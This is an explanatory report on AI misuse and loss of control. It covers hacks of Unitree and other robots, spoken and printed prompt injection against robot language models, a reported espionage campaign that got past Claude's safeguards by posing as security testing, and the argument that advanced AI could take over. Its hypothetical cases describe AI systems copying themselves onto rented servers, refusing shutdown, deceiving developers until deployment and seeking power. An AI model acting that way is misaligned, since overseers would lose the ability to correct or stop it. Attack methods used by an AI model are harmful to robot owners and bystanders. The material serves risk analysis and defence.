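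A robot can hurt someone on its owner's orders without being hacked or malfunctioning. Because the robot is doing what its user wants, alignment with the user can't be the only goal. A robot that injures a patient because it misjudges the distance to the bed is a simpler case, as long as someone can switch it off.

The break-in is harder to classify. Suppose a company tells an agent to obtain a document, and the agent finds that the quickest way is to break into another firm's servers. No person chose the crime, although the company set the task. If the company can cut the agent off within the hour, Stix and colleagues' scheme would class this as a deviation, though it might already count as loss of control under the EU Code. If the agent has left working copies of itself on machines that nobody can trace, people may no longer be able to stop it at a bearable cost. Intent can also be unclear.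 Someone who tells an agent to get the document "at all costs", knowing what it might do, hasn't quite ordered a break-in but still bears some blame.

The criminal's AI is the clearest example of misuse that ends as loss of control. It might happen like this:

1. A criminal downloads a capable model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free for anyone to copy.
2. He removes its safeguards and tells it to extort money from companies and keep itself running.
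3. The agent uses the money to rent servers under false names and puts copies of itself on them.
4. The police arrest him. He wants to cooperate, but the copies no longer accept his commands.

At the second step, the person misusing the system can still be arrested and his account closed, but by the fourth, arresting him doesn't help. *The Singapore Consensus* recognizes that loss of control could begin when people deliberately release highly agentic AI. It also notes that a model's risks spread irreversibly once its developer has released the weights. Safeguards the developer adds later don't reach the copies people already have.

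A secretly loyal robot behaves normally until its maker's interests are at stake. The maker might have trained it to pass on private conversations, or to side with the company in a conflict with the government. The robot is aligned with its maker but not with its owner, and because the maker still directs it, the danger is misuse by an insider. This could turn into loss of control if the robot learned the loyalty slightly wrong, as happened with the lesson about the coin. A robot that had learned to protect the company, when its maker meant it to obey the company's directors, might refuse their order to shut down.

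The weak part of the test is the word "bearable". Switching off one robot inconveniences its owner for an afternoon. Shutting down a power grid to stop an AI could kill people who depend on medical equipment, and governments might disagree about whether to do it. The answer can also change within days, because an agent that was easy to stop may since have made a thousand copies of itself.

### Why honest users are not enough

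The natural way to prevent misuse is to restrict access to the robot. Passwords and signed software updates keep strangers from sending it commands, and sales rules can keep dangerous models away from known criminals. These restrictions don't stop a lawful owner with bad intentions, so the robot also has to refuse some orders. But all of these measures are designed for dangers that start with a person.

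A model that had learned the wrong objective in training would still have it even if every buyer, operator and engineer were honest. It might not need to break into any system, because its operator would already have given it the passwords. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys legitimately and that then exceeds its authority. They consider the deployed agent the nearer danger because it needs only abilities that AI systems already have.

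Better alignment would reduce this danger, but Stix and colleagues doubt that it would eliminate it. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, a "pure malfunction" could start a loss of control in a system with enough access to critical infrastructure. People would therefore still need to monitor the system and have a way to intervene, even if its users were honest and the model was well aligned.

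Some precautions work against both misuse and loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task. A delivery robot that can't open the medicine store is less useful to a thief and can do less damage if its own objectives are wrong.

Other precautions reduce one risk but increase the other. A remote off switch would help a maker stop a misaligned fleet, but an attacker who got hold of it could shut down every robot in a hospital.

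## How people can hack or misuse robots and AI systems

People can use a robot to do harm by four routes. Outsiders can hack its software or trick its AI into doing something harmful, and an owner can order it to do harm. The maker may also have kept access to the robot after selling it, which a state could exploit by putting pressure on the maker. All four are misuse rather than loss of control, because a person still directs the robot. They differ in how many robots one person can reach, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

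### Breaking in: the Unitree cases

Most of the public evidence on hacking humanoids concerns Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, but this doesn't mean Unitree is the least secure maker. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, although they and others still found security flaws in it.

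In the first case, from April 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered that Unitree had pre-installed a remote access service on its Go1 robot dog. Anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch through the cameras of those online without logging in. If the owner had never changed the default password, a stranger could also take full control of the dog. Dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. US congressman John Moolenaar called the backdoor intentional, but in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether Unitree had planned it or just programmed carelessly. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a management key.

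On 20 September 2025 the same two researchers published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Every unit contained the same encryption keys, and the robot didn't check the settings it received for hidden commands. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the keys could therefore gain root access, the highest level of permission on the robot's computer. The flaw affected two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two robot dogs. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, all Unitree models run firmware (built-in software) derived from the same code.

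Makris warned that an attacker could use UniPwn to steal data and block later updates, and that an infected robot could infect others nearby on its own. The demonstration he and Finisterre published only restarted the robot. They had reported the flaw to Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July.

That September, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also described data that the G1 sends out without notifying its owner. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent reports to outside servers every 300 seconds on its battery, its posture, the torque and temperature of each joint, and the software it was running. The summary of a longer report on the same work, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists sound and pictures among the transmitted data. According to the shorter paper, the robot's software could stream both, but the researchers couldn't confirm that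 either had left the robot. The regular reports were under five kilobytes each, far too small for video. Traffic to one server reached about a megabit a second, which would be enough for compressed video, but the paper gives no breakdown of it. The shorter paper's narrower claim is safer to rely on because Alias Robotics sells protection against such problems.

A researcher at Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took about a minute to seize control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist, then made it rush at the journalist swinging its fist, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. In a stage demonstration in Shanghai, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and hit it. The robot also passed the hack by short-range radio to a second robot that wasn't connected to the network, according to Slashdot's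 *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

In December 2025 the team presented its methods at a hacker congress in Hamburg. The link between the G1 and its radio remote control had no encryption and only very weak authentication, so an attacker in radio range could take over the controls. Unitree said it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, according to heise's *39C3*. In the abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao also claim that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

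The newest case is UniBLEed, two flaws that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026 after about three months' work on a G1. One gave full control to an attacker on the robot's local network, because its chatbot software accepted files without properly checking where they would be stored. The other exposed the robot to attack over Bluetooth. Each G1 seems to have had its own key, an improvement on the shared keys in UniPwn, but Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. An attacker with the key could then complete the attack by exploiting a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software.

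Laflamme warned that an attacker who hacked a G1 robot could watch and listen through it, change how it moved or turn off its collision detection (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The G1 weighs about 40 kilograms. Laflamme also got one G1 to attack another.

Unitree responded much better this time. It began checking ownership in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000. An attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). A key collected before July might therefore still give access to a robot running old firmware. On 1 September, Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the whole attack, and Laflamme's rewards had reached $6,700 by 4 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*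 (2026).

| Case | Where an attacker could be | What researchers tested | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 backdoor, April 2025 | Anywhere with internet access | Each other's robot dogs | Unitree shut down the service |
| UniPwn, September 2025 | In Bluetooth range | A forced restart | On 29 September Unitree said most fixes were complete and would follow soon |
| G1 data transmissions, September 2025 | No break-in needed, the data went to outside servers | Ten minutes of network traffic | Unclear |
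| Darknavy's radio takeover, December 2025 | In range of the robot's radio | A recorded takeover of a G1 | Only in new hardware |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | In Bluetooth range or on the local network | Two G1s in one room | Ownership check in July 2026, then firmware that Laflamme hasn't checked |

Other makers have similar problems. Darknavy took control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without a password, and an attacker on the local network could keep the real operator from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix for these flaws.

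### Talking the AI into it

A language model receives its owner's request, a stranger's remark and the words on a poster all as tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which it should follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in speech or text that the model processes, which is called prompt injection. Using prompts to get around a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking.

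Unitree's G1 robot uses one of OpenAI's models to turn spoken requests into actions. Darknavy's researchers used spoken prompts to make the model run system commands with root access, which gave them full control of the robot. The model was easy to manipulate, but Unitree had also given it permission to run such commands. Without that permission, the same trick would have achieved much less.

An attacker may not need root access if the AI already controls the robot's body. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes how researchers in 2024 used text alone to get AI-run robots to plan dangerous acts. Printed text can also work. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* covers a 2026 demonstration at a security conference in Taiwan by VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots. VicOne held a flyer in front of a robot dog's camera, and the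 dog switched from a friendly gesture to a punch. VicOne had trained the dog's model itself, including the punch, so we can't tell from this test how often a commercial robot would react this way.

For this kind of attack, the attacker normally has to be close enough for the robot to hear a voice or see a sign. But a sentence that works on one robot may well work on every other robot running the same AI model, and it is much easier to share than a complicated exploit. Once the maker learns of the trick, it can change the model, but people keep finding new wordings.

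### Owners who mean harm

Makers restrict what their robots can do, but Darknavy's work suggests that a skilled owner, who has the password, the robot and unlimited time, can get past these restrictions before long. The cheapest version of Unitree's G1 has software limits that prevent certain complex movements. The researchers spent two weeks working out how Unitree had disguised its control program, then altered it to unlock those movements and add new ones. When given a code word, their robot threw hard punches at a test dummy.

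Many owners wouldn't need to modify a robot to misuse it. A person who steers a humanoid by teleoperation makes the decisions himself, so it doesn't matter how well the AI refuses harmful requests. Refusals matter more when the owner wants the robot to act on its own, or wants to command more robots than he could steer.

A violent person is also limited by the number of robots he can buy. A G1 costs about $20,000, so a hundred would cost about $2 million and leave purchase records. A single humanoid, with a battery that lasts two hours, gives him little that he couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. But a government or company that already owns thousands of robots could use them to seize power.

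### Access that the maker or a state keeps

The network that lets a maker repair its whole fleet at once would also let the maker, or anyone who could compel the maker, change how every robot behaves.

Since nearly all humanoids come from China, governments elsewhere worry about whom the makers answer to. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that data sent to Chinese servers falls under a cybersecurity law that could give the state access to it. Neither the Go1 backdoor nor the G1's transmissions prove that the Chinese government used or requested such access. But the Go1 showed that intent may not matter much to the owner, because a service left behind by a careless programmer can be as useful to a spy as one planted deliberately.

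A buyer can't easily rule out hidden code by testing a robot. Recording ten minutes of network traffic shows only what the robot sent during those ten minutes, and hidden code might stay inactive until it receives a command that isn't sent during the test.

### Misuse of AI without a body

Hackers have already used AI agents in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes is backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weak points to sorting stolen data, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending that the work was legitimate security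 testing.

Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The figures come from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to verify them. Still, the case had real victims, which makes it more serious in that respect than any of the Unitree demonstrations.

In biology, by contrast, a trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete a series of tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Active Site, a research organisation, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. Four people (5.2%) completed the core tasks with AI, and five (6.6%) did so without it. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to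 chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time, so its result offers little reassurance about the considerably stronger models of late 2026. It does fit the pattern that AI has been more useful for work done entirely in software. Claude could test a stolen password itself, but a novice with perfect instructions still has to keep cells alive in a dish.

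### How far an attack could spread

The UniPwn flaw can spread by itself over Bluetooth, which usually reaches only some tens of metres. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that the flaw's spread outside the laboratory would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots.

How far an infection spreads between robots depends heavily on how many have been updated. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of ten others. If 5% of those still have the flaw, it infects 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 robots on average, and the outbreak dies out. If half still have it, it infects five on average, and the outbreak grows until there are no nearby robots left to infect. A lone G1 in a university laboratory may never come within range of another. A warehouse or theme park with hundreds of identical robots would be much more vulnerable, and there will be more such places if sales keep growing.

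Attackers who go through the cloud don't need to be near the robot. For example, a researcher found that he could use a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He took control only of a second vacuum that he had bought himself, but a criminal could potentially have reached hundreds of thousands. SharkNinja has since fixed the flaw in its cloud.

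No humanoid maker has a fleet that large. The Darknavy researchers put sales of the G1 alone at over 50,000 by December 2025, but that is hard to believe when the highest count for all humanoids shipped in 2025 was about 18,000. Researchers carried out every robot takeover described above, and Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier review that found no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. Attackers may have had little reason to target a few thousand machines that are mostly used for dancing or kept in laboratories, so the lack of major public attacks is weak evidence that a larger fleet would be safe.

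AI could also make flaws faster to find. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, searching code without hints, had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. Work like Laflamme's three months on the G1 might then take days, for criminals as well as researchers. Defenders benefit only if someone fixes the flaws they find, and robot makers have a poor record of doing so. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference examined 255 published robot flaws and could confirm fixes for only 127, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true figure for robots could be higher.

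### Which defences help against whom

Giving each robot its own key addresses UniPwn's main weakness, because a key taken from one robot no longer works on the others. UniBLEed showed that this isn't enough if the maker's cloud gives the keys to strangers. The maker also has to check that the person asking for a key owns the robot.

Encrypting a software update hides its contents, but if the key is stored in the robot, someone can extract it and use it to encrypt an altered update. A digital signature avoids this problem. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that can't produce new ones. Unitree's protection was weaker. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warned in February that outsiders could alter updates for apparently all of the company's current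 models and the robots would accept them. But there was no publicly known way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner noticing.

| Defence | Break-in | Talking the AI into it | Malicious owner | Maker or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | Protects the other robots if one key leaks | No help | No help | No help |
| Signed updates | Block forged updates | No help | Make altered firmware harder to install | No help, the maker holds the signing key |
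| Few permissions for the language model | Little help | Limit the damage | Help until the owner removes them | Little help |
| Force limits built into the motors | Limit injuries | Limit injuries | Limit injuries unless he changes the parts | Limit injuries |
| Isolated Wi-Fi, Bluetooth off | Blocks most remote attacks | No help | No help | Stops most data transfers and remote commands |

The last of these is Mayoral-Vilches's short-term advice to Unitree owners. Owners who follow it lose the cloud features and automatic repairs, and it wouldn't stop an attack on the G1's separate radio remote.

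The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make some of these measures legal requirements. It covers most products with digital elements sold in the EU, though not those made only for defence. Makers must sell them without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access, collect no more data than necessary and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these rules apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, like UniBLEed, wouldn't trigger that deadline.

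A second law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, applies sooner. From 20 January 2027, it requires that malicious interference with a machine's controls not lead to a dangerous situation, as noted in Head Topics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. This requirement could matter more for humanoids than any rule about passwords, because it concerns what the robot does after somebody has broken in.

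Both laws are mainly aimed at outsiders. They can't stop an owner from using a robot to hurt people, and they rely heavily on the manufacturer, which could itself have installed a hidden backdoor. Some measures against malicious owners would also make a dishonest manufacturer harder to catch. If Unitree locked its firmware so well that nobody could program the robot to punch, Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues would find it much harder to see what data the robot was sending back to the company. He told IEEE Spectrum that, for now, "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

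## The argument that more capable AI could take over

According to the takeover argument, an AI system's own objectives could lead it to take power from people, even if nobody hacks it. The argument is much older than today's humanoid robots.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources regardless of who got hurt, because all of this would help it win. Nick Bostrom combined the two ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle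 go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a machine kind.

The argument has six premises:

1. AI systems will far exceed human ability.
2. Some of them will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Their goals may differ from ours.
4. Most goals favour gaining power and avoiding correction.
5. People will fail to correct the systems in time.
6. The systems could win.

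High ability alone isn't enough to make an AI try to take over. Chess programs have been better than any human for about twenty years, but none has tried to stay switched on, because they plan only chess moves.

### How far ability has come

Human ability isn't an obvious ceiling for AI. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument that AI could take over, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He points out that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second.

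METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person one hour. In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of about one hour. Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours in 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR has too few longer tasks to measure much beyond that.

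The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its context.

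A model may do well on benchmarks but poorly in a messy workplace, because benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The models' abilities also vary within AI research, where they generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging.

Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. A model could meet this condition even if it couldn't get a humanoid robot up off the floor.

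### AI that helps to build AI

Good's intelligence explosion depends on what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps to make the next version. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this loop could run through a whole organisation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres just as well as through the single program rewriting its own code that people often picture. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. It says that nobody has reached that point and that it isn't inevitable.

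Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveats that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

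In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, the research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the actual gain may be larger, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace.

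Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that staff surveys on this subject are hard to calibrate. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it.

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* why it might not be. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress slows even when AI does all the research. They therefore looked for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

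Their rough calculation starts from the efficiency of AI algorithms, which has about tripled each year, so the same ability needs a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. To keep up that pace, companies have had to roughly triple their research effort each year by adding staff and computing power. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index (6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1). If a model seven points better could triple the research effort by itself, AI would supply all the growth that companies now pay for. Any stronger effect would make progress accelerate by itself. The threshold is roughly 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

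Progress so far seems to fall short of a 15% productivity gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster at all. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), while 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

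That result is only mildly reassuring, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The latest points may therefore be worth more than 9%. However, experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the loop might work only for tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Some research also can't be sped up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic concedes that no AI could find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades.

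A takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith puts less weight on one than earlier writers did. If AI took thirty years to become far more capable than people, it could still end up with the wrong goals, although people would have had much longer to notice and fix them.

### Goals that last and goals that go wrong

Carlsmith counts an AI system as having a goal if it uses a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans to achieve an objective. The system doesn't have to want anything in the way a person does. A coding agent that tries another repair when the first one fails its test has a goal in this sense.

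It is less clear that AI systems will have goals that outlast their tasks. An agent that stops once it has fixed a software bug has little reason to make a five-year plan to gain power. Carlsmith also allows that companies might get most of what they want from collections of specialised systems, none of which plans this broadly.

The usual reply is that long-term planning is worth money. A customer would rather have an agent that can run a project for a month than one that needs new instructions every hour. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, which shows that companies want agents that can do long tasks. But an agent can spend a month on a project without caring what happens the month after, and higher scores on METR's tests don't show whether it would care.

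If AI systems acquire lasting goals, those goals may not be the ones developers intended. Developers mostly train a model by rewarding its behavior and can't simply write the objective into it. The agent that ignored the coin was trained this way and learned the wrong goal.

A very intelligent system would probably realise what its makers had meant, but it could understand their wish without adopting it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and it would never discover that it ought to win.

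A better objection is that developers have a lot of control over what they build. They choose the training data, test the result and can train it again. This weakens the comparison that writers on AI risk sometimes make with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against power-seeking during training would help a lot.

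That method can remove only the power-seeking that developers can see. A system that behaves well only until it is deployed would get the same test results as one that shares its developers' aims. Carlsmith doesn't know how common such deceptive systems would be. They would have to care about something far enough in the future to make waiting worthwhile, so any reason to doubt that AI systems will have lasting goals is also a reason to doubt that they will deceive developers in this way.

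### Why many goals favour power

An instrumental goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. A robot can't fetch water if someone switches it off. An AI system looking for a cancer drug could test more candidates with more computers, and it wouldn't find a drug if its operators changed its objective. Omohundro and Bostrom concluded that people can predict some of what an advanced system would seek without knowing its final goal.

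An AI system with a reason to stay in operation might work against the people trying to stop it, even if it didn't hate anyone, and it might be more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Even if power would be useful to an AI, it may not be worth seizing. Most people could achieve more of what they want with a billion dollars and an army, yet few attempt a coup, because they would probably fail and most of them also think it would be wrong. The claim that most possible goals would give an AI a reason to seek power is also a weak guide to how real AIs will behave. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals, so training may produce unusually safe ones.

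The argument is that a system has more reason to try to seize power as it becomes more capable, because it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a system expects to achieve 60% of its goals by cooperating with people, 90% by seizing power successfully, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 ÷ 90, or about 67%. The system would therefore cooperate if its chance were 50% but try to take over if its chance rose to 80%, even though its goals hadn't changed. Its developers could have learned little about what it would do later from its good behavior while it was weak.

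The same calculation shows why many systems would never attempt a takeover. If cooperation gave a system 89% of what it wanted, it would need to be almost 99% sure of success before trying. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one glass of water would gain practically nothing from ruling the world. And a system that had learned a strong aversion to harming people might refuse even if success were certain. So the premise is most convincing for a system with ambitious, open-ended goals and no such aversion.

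### Whether people would correct it in time

People often respond to dangerous technology before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith expects early failures, perhaps AI systems that steal money or seize control of infrastructure, many of them containable. After such an incident, companies could recall products and governments could pass laws or ban certain systems. High-profile nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and countries have largely avoided human cloning even though some of the technology exists.

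People might still fail to correct AI systems because caution costs money. If a safer system is slower or less useful, the careful company loses business to a careless one, and the danger remains even if only some companies are careless. If a system hid its aims, people wouldn't know what to correct until late. If AI research speeds up, they would also have less time between the first serious failure and the arrival of a system too capable to contain.

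Political disagreement can also slow the response. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Companies monitor their agents, but people can't read everything that 30,000 agents do. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action on its main internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. That may be a sensible use of human attention, but it means that correction already depends largely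 on AI systems noticing what other AI systems do wrong.

### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

Even if nobody corrected the system in time, it would still need the means to take over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, doubt that intelligence would provide them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no power stations or vaccines.

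Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system could be extremely capable and still have little power, because people decide what it can access. They recommend audits, fail-safes, automatic circuit breakers and giving each system only the permissions it needs. They consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent, partly because it conflates capability with power.

They also expect AI to spread slowly. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its innovation (turning it into useful products) and its diffusion through society. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products". Factory owners took decades to benefit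 fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have many chances to correct its faults before it runs anything vital.

The claim about tools only partly answers the argument, because people had to invent the tools. An AI system that did research much faster than people might also invent better ones, though it would need laboratories and factories for many of them. Other routes to power need only a computer and an internet connection. Carlsmith lists hacking, earning or stealing money, renting computing power to run more copies, and persuading or paying people to help. Copies of one system might also coordinate better than any human organisation.

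A few important places could adopt AI quickly even if the wider economy adopts it slowly. Law firms may take twenty years to trust AI, but the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. The most capable models also exist first inside the companies that build them. If one tried to take over, it might start there, with access to valuable computers and its own code, before the wider economy had adopted AI.

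Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that people could turn to jobs that used their brains after machines replaced muscle power, but that it is hard to say what they would turn to if machines took over mental work too. These replies weaken the historical comparison, but they do not show that an AI system would win a conflict.

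Carlsmith thinks a takeover attempt would be far from certain to succeed. A power-seeking system would face the security of its own time, which might include thousands of well-behaved AI systems looking for intruders. A system that outperforms the best individual hacker or scientist may still not outperform a government that has its own AI. On the comparison between humans and other species, he says that many of chimpanzees' advantages over mice never put them in charge of the mice. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong when applied to a clever system with few permissions, but weaker if companies and governments have spent years giving such systems more access because they were useful.

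### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His six premises divide the argument differently from the list above. For instance, he considers separately whether anyone would have good reason to build the dangerous systems. He gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

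| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
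| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Modest increases in the third, fourth and fifth figures, from 40%, 65% and 40% to 55%, 75% and 50%, would double the result to 10.2%.

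Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks arguments of this form tend to give probabilities that are too low, a mistake he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance would be about 2%, but he won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later stages should go up.

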